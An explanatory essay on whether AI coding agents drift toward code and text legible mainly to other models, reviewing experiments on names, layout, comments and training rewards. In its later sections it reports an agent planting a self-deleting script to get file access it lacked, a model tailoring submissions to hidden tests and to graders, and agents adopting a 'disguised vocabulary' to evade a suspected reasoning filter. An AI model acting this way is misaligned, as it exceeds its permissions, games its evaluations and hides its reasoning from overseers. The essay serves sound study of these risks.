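# Whether AI Coding Agents Drift Toward Code and Documents Legible Mainly to Other AI Systems

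## Two readers of the same code, and what drift would mean

A coding agent is a language model that writes code in a loop with tools that compile, run or test it (Willison, 2026). It can also read and edit a project's files and propose changes. Agents now produce a good deal of new software. Willison, a programmer who blogs about these systems, reported in July 2026 that an agent called Claude Tag lands 65% of the product changes for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of performance fixes, drew on 71,677 change proposals that agents had opened. Agents also do more and more of the reading of code, which raises the question of whether their work will stay readable for people or drift towards a form that suits mainly other models.

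### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the short units of text that a model takes in and produces, and that providers usually charge by. The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call, for example to list a directory or run the tests. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. Teaching slides from UT Austin stress that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. The loop stops when the model requests no more tools and writes a closing message.

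Apart from its training, the model has only that growing text to work from. The text's length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one run, including both input and output. A long job may involve hundreds of tool calls and fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. One of these is an encrypted block that preserves the model's representation of the earlier work in a form the user cannot read.

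Artifacts are anything an agent leaves for a later reader after the session ends, most obviously code and its comments. Changes to a shared project usually arrive as a pull request, a proposed set of edits with a title and description that somebody reviews before the edits join the main code. In Microsoft's *The comments that go into code* (2026), Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, distinguishes pull request descriptions from comments. A description is meant to convince one reviewer, at one moment, that the change is right, while a comment has to keep making sense to people who never saw the pull request.

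Coding agents have brought a new kind of document into software projects, the context file, a text file of instructions for any agent working on the project, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to the one in SQLite, a widely used database, the project does not accept agent-written code, but its human developers will look at a concise, well-written pull request as a proof of concept before rewriting the change themselves. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with context files. In its own tests, agents followed the files' instructions well but did not solve significantly more tasks with them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 context files and found that they are generally long and difficult to read, and that developers keep revising them, which they seldom do with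 ordinary documentation.

The next reader of all this may be a reviewer deciding whether to accept a change, a maintainer who has to fix or extend the code two years later, or an outside auditor checking it for security or legal compliance. The reader may equally be another agent. Willison reports that people on the Claude Code team still review critical changes by hand, while the outer layers of the product rely increasingly on automated review.

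### How the two readers differ

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once. Experienced programmers compensate by using what psychologists of programming call beacons, familiar features such as an informative variable name or a standard loop, to guess what code does without tracing every line. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe how readers without these beacons fall back on working through single statements, which is slower and more error-prone. But a maintainer remembers a project for years. She may know why a limit is there and who complained the last time somebody removed it, though no file records either fact.

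A model has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) note in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that it can attend to the whole of a very long text, while human memory loses detail with distance. But a new session starts with no memory of the last one unless somebody supplies notes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what users need from coding agents, list having to re-explain the project each time as a common complaint, and observe that an agent's "memory" is often just a collection of indexed text files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises saving temporary context as files. An agent needs everything written down more than a human colleague does, and length is less of a problem for it.

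Human legibility is how quickly and correctly a competent person who did not watch the work can understand an artifact. Machine legibility is how reliably a language model can understand the artifact and change it correctly, and how little compute it needs to do so. Drift is a fall in human legibility relative to machine legibility over time. As a formula, it would be the difference between the change in human legibility and the change in machine legibility.

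One baffling file is therefore not evidence of drift. Establishing drift requires comparing how legible code is to humans and to models on at least two dates. The same model has to read the code each time, because drift is a change in relative legibility and models improve. A file that nobody has touched since last year is more legible to this year's model than it was to last year's, and switching models would make that improvement look like a decline in the code.

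### One function, three versions

Here is a function in the language Java that works out a library's late fee, written the way most style guides would want it.

```java
static int lateFeeCents(int daysLate, boolean isMember) {
    int graceDays = isMember ? 7 : 3;
    if (daysLate <= graceDays) {
        return 0;
    }
    int chargedDays = daysLate - graceDays;
    int fee = chargedDays * 25;
    // The library's rules cap every fee at 1000 cents.
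    return Math.min(fee, 1000);
}
```

This version serves both readers. The names show the code's purpose, the layout shows which line belongs to which condition, and the comment gives a reason that cannot be inferred from the arithmetic. The next version does the same computation without the layout, names or comment.

```java
static int a(int b,boolean c){int d=c?7:3;if(b<=d){return 0;}int e=b-d;int f=e*25;return Math.min(f,1000);}
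```

Losing layout and losing names have quite different effects. Layout matters to people at least sometimes. In *Indentation in Source Code* (Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2023), 20 students and professionals worked out what short Java programs would print, and they took 179% more time on average when the code had no indentation. The programs consisted of nested conditions, where indentation lets readers skip whole branches, so the effect is probably smaller for most other code. Seven of the twelve earlier experiments that the same researchers list found no effect.

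*The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on filling gaps in code with and without its formatting. Removing the formatting cut input tokens by 24.5% on average and barely changed the scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 79.1% to 80.0%, though Gemini 1.5 did worse when only one kind of formatting was missing. Removing formatting therefore makes code slower for people to read and cheaper for models to process. It is also about the least worrying example of such a change, because a formatting tool can restore the layout. The paper's converter takes 76 milliseconds per sample.

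No tool can restore names with the same certainty. Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions. Uninformative names added about a minute to the average time of 140 seconds, but lowered accuracy only from 40.46% to 38.68%. That small drop probably understates how much names help, because even the unaltered functions had a neutral placeholder as the function name. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same tasks to seven small models. The best model was about as accurate without meaningful names as with them (64.2% against 63.8%), but its accuracy fell to 51.8% when the names were misleading. The students' accuracy with misleading names was 38.02%, barely lower than with meaningless ones.

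Predicting an output is a narrow test, though, and models lose much more when asked what the code is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarise whole classes, which are larger units of code than functions. Removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7, with GPT-4o also doing the grading, and its summaries tended to turn into line-by-line narration. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that performance generally declined across several tasks as names became less informative, but declined less where the answer could be recovered from nearby code. All these experiments used models well behind the current ones, so the gaps may have narrowed. However, some of the lost information can't be recovered by any model. A strong model will still compute that the stripped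 function returns 75 for a member who is ten days late, but neither it nor a person can tell from that line that the function concerns library books, or that 1000 is a rule and not a guess.

The third version restores the names and layout and has a different fault.

```java
static int lateFeeCents(int daysLate, boolean isMember) {
    int graceDays = isMember ? 7 : 3; // option B, as agreed
    if (daysLate <= graceDays) { // was <, see the failing case above
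        return 0;
    }
    int chargedDays = daysLate - graceDays;
    int fee = chargedDays * 25;
    // Keep the cap for now.
    return Math.min(fee, 1000);
}
```

Each comment refers to a choice between options, a failed test, or a postponed decision from the session that produced the code. A maintainer can still follow the arithmetic, but the comments slow her down, and "for now" in one of them may lead her to remove a cap that the library's rules require.

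An agent in a fresh session is no better placed. The nearest evidence comes from *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which four weaker models wrote code after being given comments by strong models. Comments describing a correct solution raised the success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8. Rewording or compressing a good comment made little difference, but removing its specific information lowered the success rate. "Option B, as agreed" gives a newcomer no specific information. The experiment tested writing new code, not reading old code, so its numbers do not transfer directly, but there is little reason to expect a fresh agent to understand such a remark.

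Only an agent that still has the session in its context window, or a successor that inherits a record of it, can understand the comments. This makes the third version the most interesting for the question of drift. Today it hurts both people and new agents. If agents routinely passed session records to one another, in something like Codex's encrypted summaries, the same comments would become clear to those agents but stay obscure to everyone else.

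### Three patterns that look alike

A maintainer may find recent code harder to read for any of three reasons. The simplest is that the work has become worse for every reader. Wang and colleagues compared agents' successful fixes with human developers' fixes for the same bugs. For every model they checked, more than 15% of the agent's patches were over one and a half times as long as the human one, most often because of wordy code or changes that nobody had requested. Longer patches give a person more to check, and give a model more tokens to process and more chances to make mistakes. This pattern would show up if people and one fixed model were given the same tasks on older and newer work, and both did worse on the newer work by a similar margin.

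Deliberate design for agents can also cause drift. The database company DoltHub (2026) argues on its blog for leaving comments out because "the code reader is an agent, not a human." Context files and OpenAI's agent-written repository are also designed for agents. Such design may well reduce human legibility, which would count as drift, but somebody chose it and can reverse it. The choice normally leaves a trace in a style guide, a context file or the instructions to the agent. If the oddity disappears when the agent repeats the same task without the instruction, the cause was design.

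The third pattern is a learned tendency, in which training makes a model more likely to produce work that suits machine readers even though no one asked for it. There is little doubt that training instils habits of some kind. nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026) lists code comments among the subjects that the makers of many different agents repeatedly have to give their models instructions about, and takes this as a sign of a built-in bias. But a bad habit with comments can hinder people and models equally. A habit counts as the third pattern only if it persists without instruction and hinders people more than it hinders models.

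Even then, the agent might be copying the style of the code around it. The cleanest test would give the same tasks to one model before and after a stage of training, in a new repository with no existing style to copy, and then have people and a fixed model work with the results. The companies that train the leading models have the earlier versions, but outside researchers mostly have to use open models or compare successive public releases, which differ in many ways besides that stage of training.

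## Whether code that is easy for people is also easy for models

Drift could hardly occur if everything that helped people read code helped models just as much. There is good reason to expect something close to this, because models learned to read code from programs that people wrote, and those programs are repetitive enough that a model can predict much of what comes next. A function named `sortByDate` nearly always sorts by date, so a model learns to treat the name as evidence of what the function does, as a programmer does. Unfamiliar code should be harder for models for the same reason, and *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that agents use more tokens in programming languages with little training data.

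However, some conventions exist to reduce how much people have to remember, and these may not help a model. People and models may also benefit from the same feature in very different amounts. The size of each effect matters as much as its direction, because drift concerns relative legibility. A messy change that takes up a maintainer's afternoon but adds only a few cents to the cost of running an agent would count as drift, even though it hurts both.

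### Simple structure

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested the idea with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each file. CodeScene's software checks Python files for 25 "code smells", such as deeply nested loops or functions with too many arguments, and lowers the score according to their number and severity. Files that score 9 or more count as healthy. The score is meant to capture how hard a file is for people to understand, and in earlier work by some of the same researchers it matched human judgements of maintainability better than competing metrics.

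The researchers took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them healthy, and asked models to refactor each one, which means improving its design without changing what it does. Contest problems come with tests, so a failed test showed that the model had broken the program. Five mid-sized open models worked on all 5,000 files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 1,000, once from a plain prompt and once inside Claude Code. The table shows how often each one broke a program.

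| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, plain prompt | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |

All five open models did significantly better on healthy code. Neither difference for Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only about 500 files in each group, the experiment could have missed a real gap of several points. Claude Code's figures are also low partly because it made cautious changes. In over 60% of its successful refactorings, it mostly renamed variables and tidied the formatting, so the score did not change.

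The healthy and unhealthy files were different programs, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Unhealthy files may solve harder problems, and they give a model more to fix and so more chances to break something. CodeHealth was also a weak predictor for individual files. Borg and colleagues combined it with file length and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and predicted which refactorings would fail only slightly better than by guessing. Most of that small improvement came from CodeHealth. Contest code is also unusual, and few of the files scored below 7, so the results are little evidence about really bad code. Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, which sells the metric and would benefit from a strong result. The lack of a clear effect for the best model is easier to trust because it goes against the company's interest.

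*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared two versions of each of six repositories, which avoided the problem of comparing different programs. An agent made three tidy repositories messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and folding small functions into the code that called them. The other three were untidy, and an agent cleaned them up. The test suites confirmed that both versions behaved the same. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. Trivedi and Schmitt measured cleanliness by counting warnings from SonarQube, a code checker made by their employer, SonarSource.

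The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. On the cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. These are averages over very noisy data. When the agent repeated one task on one version ten times, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11.

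Two of the tasks suggest why the results vary so much. In commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the cleanup replaced each of two switch statements, several hundred lines long, with a short dispatcher and about ten named functions. The agent then needed 35% fewer input tokens for a task there, although the files were no shorter, because it could search for the right function by name. In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the cleanup left the central logic alone and spread the surrounding work over more functions, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. Splitting code up seems to help an agent when the names of the pieces let it skip most of them. Otherwise, it gives the agent more places to look.

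Experiments with obfuscated code, which does the same thing as the original but is deliberately hard to read, allow a more direct comparison with people. One obfuscation method, control-flow flattening, splits a function's loops and branches into separate steps and adds a dispatcher that decides which step runs next. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues found that this lowered the best small model's accuracy at predicting outputs from 63.8% to 57.0%. Students' accuracy on the same functions fell by a similar amount, from 40.5% to 34.2%. The model's loss came almost entirely from the JavaScript functions, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 45%, compared with a drop from 70% to 69% in Python.

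Le and colleagues also compared which tasks were hard for the students and which were hard for the models. The correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason step by step, and close to zero for the other three. Reasoning models may therefore share more human difficulties than older code models did, but all seven models were small, and two of the four reasoning models got only about one task in twenty right.

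Overall, simple structure seems to help both people and models, but stronger models lose less without it. The open models in Borg and colleagues' study broke far more programs when the code was unhealthy, while Claude Code, working on full repositories, used only a few percent more tokens. Neither study gave its tasks to people, so neither can show how much more messy code hinders people than models. If it hinders people much more, the overlap between what helps people and what helps models offers limited protection against drift. An agent that can pass its tests in a messy repository with only slightly more tokens gets little feedback that would lead it to keep the repository tidy.

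### Names

Names matter more than structure in the experiments with current agents, although part of the effect comes from memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 problems from well-known Python projects. The researchers replaced each project's own names with other plausible words (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and changed the bug reports to match. GPT-5.1 then solved 37.2% of the problems, down from 44.6%, and used 162% more input tokens. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8% and used more than three times as many input tokens.

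Reordering the functions in a file, or rewriting code near the bug without changing what it does, lowered the success rates by at most 3.4 points. But the researchers made those changes only in code related to the fix, while the renaming covered the whole project.

The models had probably seen many of these projects in training. When Chen and colleagues showed each model only parts of the bug reports, it gave details that those parts did not reveal, such as the name of an affected file, for more than 65% of the problems. They therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that were newer than the model. They made all their changes at once (new names, reordered functions, rewritten code and reworded bug reports), so this test does not isolate the effect of renaming. The model solved 19 problems (17.27%) both with and without the changes, while its input tokens rose by 22%. On the older problems,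 the same combination had lowered its success rate from 46.8% to 35.6% and raised its input tokens by 255%. Nineteen solved problems are too few to rule out a small drop in success. Still, the contrast suggests that unfamiliar names would hinder an agent much less in a company's private code, which no model can have memorised, than the results on the older problems imply.

The replacement names in this experiment were also slightly misleading, since a query is not a ledger. A project full of meaningless names like `a` and `b` might therefore affect agents differently.

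In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues found a similar link between names and memory. They changed the inputs to known programs and asked models for the new outputs. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old, published output for nine contest programs with their original names, but for only five when the names were strings that were hard to tell apart and three when they were misleading. Meaningful names can thus raise a model's score by helping it recall an answer, which has little to do with understanding and doesn't help a maintainer.

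Names also matter less when the code contains a recognisable algorithm. GPT-4o's summaries of contest solutions scored 73.4 with the original names and 70.1 without them, a much smaller loss than on ordinary classes. The late-fee function contains no such algorithm. Most business software is probably more like that function than like a contest solution, because its rules come from people's decisions.

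Agents also use names to find code. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to locate the files behind six bug reports. The model could use plain text search or a language server, a tool that tracks where a program defines and uses each name. Given a free choice, it ran 50 text searches and never used the language server. This was a very small test, and the reports usually contained the relevant name, but it shows why an agent benefits from names that match the words people use for a feature. A search for `lateFee` will find `lateFeeCents` but not a variable named `a`. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for dedicated code-search models, every model tested did much worse after the researchers replaced the names with neutral placeholders, and worse still with random names.

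Misleading names may even hurt models more than people. Shen and colleagues asked models to choose which of two descriptions matched a function. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with either the original names or neutral placeholders, but only 76% of the time when the names came from the unrelated function that the wrong option described. By contrast, misleading names lowered students' accuracy barely more than meaningless names did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

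GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but a newer one has a related weakness. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it rewrote obfuscated code to be readable. An agent that does this during ordinary maintenance would pass the wrong names on to every later reader, human or machine.

### Layout

The clearest conflict between what suits people and what suits models concerns indentation, spaces and line breaks. The table gives the results of Pan and colleagues' formatting experiment by language for four of the stronger models. Each cell shows the share of input tokens saved by removing the formatting, then the change in the percentage of problems solved.

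| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 29.9%, +0.6 | 35.7%, +0.5 | 42.0%, 0.0 | 33.9%, +2.5 |
| C++ | 30.8%, +0.7 | 28.9%, 0.0 | 34.0%, −1.3 | 33.7%, −1.9 |
| C# | 22.3%, −0.9 | 22.7%, −2.6 | 29.7%, −1.0 | 26.2%, +1.0 |
| Python | 7.4%, +3.4 | 4.7%, +2.5 | 5.6%, +0.6 | 9.4%, +5.1 |

Removing formatting saves little in Python because indentation and most line breaks are part of the grammar. Across all ten models, the largest drop in accuracy was 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 on C++. Four of the gains in accuracy were statistically significant, but none of the drops were. Morzeck and colleagues found that people, by contrast, read nested code much more slowly without indentation.

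Even when their input had no formatting, the models still wrote formatted code, only about 2.5% shorter than a neatly formatted version would have been. The formatting presumably comes from the human code in their training data. After Pan and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on just 50 unformatted Java examples, the models produced 24.8% and 35.9% fewer output tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. Simply instructing the models to omit formatting was less reliable. It worked well for GPT-4o in Java, C++ and C#, but Gemini 1.5 deleted spaces that the languages required, and its score in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

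The evidence on newer models is thin and less one-sided. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified, using agents that receive a project's code directly in the prompt. Removing the spaces around operators cut average input from 87,325 tokens to 80,132. GPT-5-mini did slightly better than GPT-4.1 after light compression, but its performance fell faster as compression grew stronger. The stronger versions combined several changes, including removing comments, so the decline may have little to do with layout. The result still shows that a newer model is not always more tolerant of compressed code.

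Agents might also need line breaks because of the tools they use. Text-search tools usually print each line that contains a match, so a match in a one-line file would return the whole file. Tools that show what changed between two versions of a file also work line by line. Pan and colleagues gave the models the relevant code directly, so their experiment could not detect either problem. For an agent that has to search a large repository, one-line files might easily use more tokens than they save. The simplest arrangement is the one Pan and colleagues propose, which is to store the code formatted and remove the formatting only when sending it to the model, so that people can still read the code as before.

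### Comments, duplication and file length

Comments use tokens every time an agent reads them. In the minification experiment, removing comments cut the average input by about 11%, and removing docstrings, the descriptions at the top of Python functions, cut it by about 22%. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on their content. Trivedi and Schmitt point out that a one-line note that a function must stay in sync with another file can redirect an agent's whole search, while a comment that paraphrases the next line only adds length.

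They also checked whether differences in comments explained their main result. In one repository, the cleaner version had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messier one, and the agent originally used about as many tokens on both. After the researchers removed redundant comments and matched the rest as closely as possible, the agent needed 18% fewer input tokens on the cleaner version, or 13% fewer after adjusting for the length of the files it read. This suggests that the redundant comments had been hiding an advantage of the cleaner code. However, the comment cleanup involved many manual decisions, and there were few runs. The experiment also does not show the effect of comments that explain a reason, which are the ones a maintainer would miss most. Borg and colleagues removed all comments before they began, so their results do not show this either.

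Duplicated code should be bad for both people and models, because anyone who fixes one copy has to find the others. An agent may have an advantage in finding exact copies, since it can search an entire project in seconds, but not in finding copies that have diverged. None of these experiments tested duplication by itself. Trivedi and Schmitt introduced it together with other kinds of mess, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

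The effect of file length is just as uncertain. Length predicted little in Borg and colleagues' study, as expected, because they chose only files of 60 to 120 lines, partly to keep length from affecting the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that students' accuracy generally fell as functions got longer, but all their functions had fewer than 15 lines. Neither study covered files of 3,000 lines, which a person has to scroll through and remember, while an agent may read the whole file or search for one function and ignore the rest. Somebody might also create such a file on purpose to save agents from opening many small ones, so a direct comparison would be useful.

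The table compares the six features. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far isolated the feature for that reader.

| Feature | People | Models | Do their interests coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Good names save time | Good names help with search and with recognising purpose; misleading ones can do serious harm | Yes |
| Structure | Flattened control flow lowers accuracy | Untidy code causes errors in weaker models and mostly extra cost in a strong agent | Yes, but probably to different degrees |
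| Layout | Indentation can save much time in nested code | Formatting costs tokens and adds little accuracy when the model is handed the code | No, though agents that search may need line breaks |
| Comments | Untested | Redundant comments add cost; the value of comments that give reasons is untested | Unknown |
| Duplication | Untested | Untested | Probably, but without direct evidence |
| File length | Tested only in very short functions | Untested in long files | Unknown |

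## Training and working conditions that could favour machine readers

Untidy structure and missing layout hinder a strong agent only a little, so an agent could write code that is much harder for people to read but almost as easy for models. Whether agents do so depends on what their training rewards and whom they usually write for. Several pressures could affect this, and some favour code that people can read.

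### Human code as the starting point

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and people wrote much of the code in that collection. A freshly pretrained model therefore writes code roughly as programmers do, with indentation, descriptive names and comments, even though it hasn't been specifically trained to make code readable.

In Pan and colleagues' formatting experiment, models kept this habit when given unformatted prompts, but it weakened after very little training. Pretraining gives a model its initial habits, and later training can change them quickly.

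Training data is also becoming less purely human. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two levels of safeguards, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. Public repositories contain more and more agent-written code. If that code has a style of its own, future models may learn to treat that style as normal. This is conjecture, and the effect would depend on how developers filter their data.

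### Rewards that depend only on tests

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the simplest reward comes from running tests. For an attempt *y*:

```
r(y) = 1 if y passes all the tests
r(y) = 0 otherwise
```

The readable version of the late-fee function and the one-line version with names like `a` and `b` both score 1. The tests compare only the values the function returns, so this reward does not favour clear code over obscure code.

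But equal scores do not keep the style constant. A common training method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to the difference. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some tasks, 80 in a clear style and 20 in a terse one. If 52 pass, the average reward is 0.52.

| Style | Attempts | Passes | Pass rate | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
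| Clear | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80 × (0.50 − 0.52) = −1.6 |
| Terse | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 × (0.60 − 0.52) = +1.6 |

Training on these attempts would make the terse style more common. In general, if a share *p* of attempts is terse, the average reward is *p* times the terse pass rate plus (1 − *p*) times the clear pass rate. Raising *p* therefore raises the average reward if terse attempts pass more often and lowers it if clear ones do, so training favours whichever style passes more often, whatever the reason. If both pass equally often, training doesn't consistently favour either, though chance differences can still shift the style a little.

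Training can reinforce terse code even if the terseness does not help the agent succeed. An agent that reruns the tests and corrects its mistakes is more likely to pass, and it may also be more likely to leave remarks like "was <, see the failing case above". Because the reward is for the whole attempt, training reinforces the remark along with the useful habit. The results of *Talking to Itself While Coding* suggest that some comments may also help the agent that writes them. Scoring ends when the tests have run, so training can reward a comment for helping to finish the current task but not for helping a maintainer two years later.

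By the same argument, training sometimes favours human readers. If informative names and simple structure help an agent avoid mistakes during a long task, attempts that have them will pass more often. The experiments on names and structure suggest some such benefit. Training should give much less support to layout and to comments that record the reason for a rule.

How much any of this affects real agents is uncertain. Training does fit models to the way developers score them. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5, it found cases where the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch rather than by what it had been asked to do. That finding concerns correctness, not style. Developers also don't rely only on tests. In some of the coding tasks used to train Mythos 5, another model graded its behaviour, and that grade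 counted toward the reward.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can score qualities that tests don't measure, such as the clarity of an explanation, so it could help keep output readable for humans if its standards matched theirs.

One user of coding agents, trying to explain why the agents' messages are so often unclear, suggests that the judge scoring them in training has usually read the whole working session. A judge that has seen every command and error message will understand "option B, as agreed" and has no reason to mark it down, so the agent would learn to write as if every reader had been present. This explanation fits the complaint well, but it is a guess that the user did not test.

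There is better evidence that judges affect how an agent presents its work. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each of a set of coding transcripts and used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into words, to look for descriptions in which the model seemed to be aware of a grader. These were much more common in the training tasks where Anthropic thought model judges were easiest to exploit, and they became more frequent as training went on. The model almost never mentioned a grader in its visible text. Such descriptions can be wrong, but a second, simpler measure of internal activity showed a similar pattern.

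The researchers then suppressed the internal signals associated with graders while the model worked on some of those tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or say that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests that the judges had been rewarding these habits. The researchers noticed little effect on the content or implementation of the solutions, though they did not measure this.

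These habits add text that neither a maintainer nor another agent needs, so they look more like work that is worse for every reader than like drift. They may also be weaker outside training. Signs of grader awareness were rare in transcripts of Anthropic's own everyday use, and the habits became less common when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests. All these tests used a slightly different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

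### Writing for other models

Much of what an agent writes is not read first by a human, including its instructions to subagents (other agents it starts to do parts of a job) and notes for its own later sessions. During one test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed. It planted a self-deleting script that would grant it access later, and wrote a note telling any later session to install the solution directly and remove the "hook" if the folder had become writable. The note is in plain English, but someone who found it by itself would not know what the hook did or why it was there. According to Anthropic, the agent had also explained the script in comments and in its final message.

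The user who wrote about judges also suspects that agents' prose adapts to models because agents practise communicating with them often in training and almost never with people. The effect on the prose would depend on which models read it. A subagent usually starts with little or no record of the session, so a vague reference to an earlier decision may make it fail at its task, which may lower the main agent's reward. Writing for subagents should therefore encourage self-contained messages, which are also good for people. Writing for a judge or successor that has the full record doesn't encourage them, because that reader can fill in the gaps.

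A sentence full of coined terms and stacked nouns takes a person effort to understand, while a model can process it with almost no extra computation. Writing for models might therefore produce text that contains every necessary fact but is exhausting for people to read. That would be drift even if the text contained no private code and a patient reader could eventually work it out. I expect this to be a more common outcome than a secret language, but no experiment has isolated it.

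An agent also cannot tell how closely its user has been following the work. Someone who comes back after several hours needs a longer report than someone who watched.

Agents that stay in contact for long periods can develop a shared vocabulary without being told to. In an experiment published in September 2026, the company Emergence ran simulated societies of agents. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models coined "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others. Agents built on Mistral's models warned each other that "the ledger remembers", a phrase that appeared more than 5,000 times. The experiment is evidence that agents form jargon, but not that the jargon favours machine readers. The researchers could explain many of the phrases, and the article describes no test of whether a new model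 understood them better than a person did. The agents were also not writing software, and human groups invent slang too.

Agents are occasionally obscure on purpose. In one faulty setup at Anthropic, several Mythos 5 agents working in the same folder kept shutting down each other's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed only one such episode.

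### Copying the surrounding code

A model continues the text it is given, so the code already in a repository influences what an agent adds. The agent tends to keep to the maintainers' conventions, which helps people when the project is tidy, but it may add more cryptic names if the project is already full of them. Its additions then become examples for the next agent. An odd habit could spread through the project this way without further training, although something else would have to start it.

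Direct evidence for such a cycle is thin. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept misleading names when it rewrote obfuscated code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives advice for when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it, but duplicating code differs from imitating its style. The models in Pan and colleagues' experiment did not imitate the missing layout at all. Names may spread more easily than layout because new code has to use the existing names to work.

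### Token prices and length penalties

Every comment and line break costs money when a model reads or writes it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 20-token comment costs 0.08 cents to write and 0.016 cents each time the model processes it, before any discounts. If a maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour, saving her one minute pays for 6,250 readings of the comment.

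Prices therefore give little reason to delete a useful comment. A company with a large bill could be more tempted by the savings from removing formatting everywhere. But prices can change the model's style only if people react to them, either in their instructions or in how they train it.

Developers can build the cost into training with a length penalty. If *L* is the number of tokens in an attempt and λ is a small positive number, the reward becomes:

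```
reward = r(y) − λL
```

If two attempts pass the tests, the shorter one now scores higher, so the one-line late-fee function would always beat the readable version. Unlike a reward based only on tests, this one directly favours terse code.

The effect of a length penalty depends largely on which tokens it counts. A penalty on the model's reasoning alone would shorten the reasoning and might leave the code unchanged. Outside commentators often assume that developers use length penalties, but this assumption is not evidence of which tokens the penalties cover. The overlong patches that Wang and colleagues found give little reason to think that code is strongly penalised for length.

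### Dense and illegible reasoning

The best-documented change in how models write is in their reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces for itself before it acts or answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing. On rare occasions, passages were almost completely illegible.

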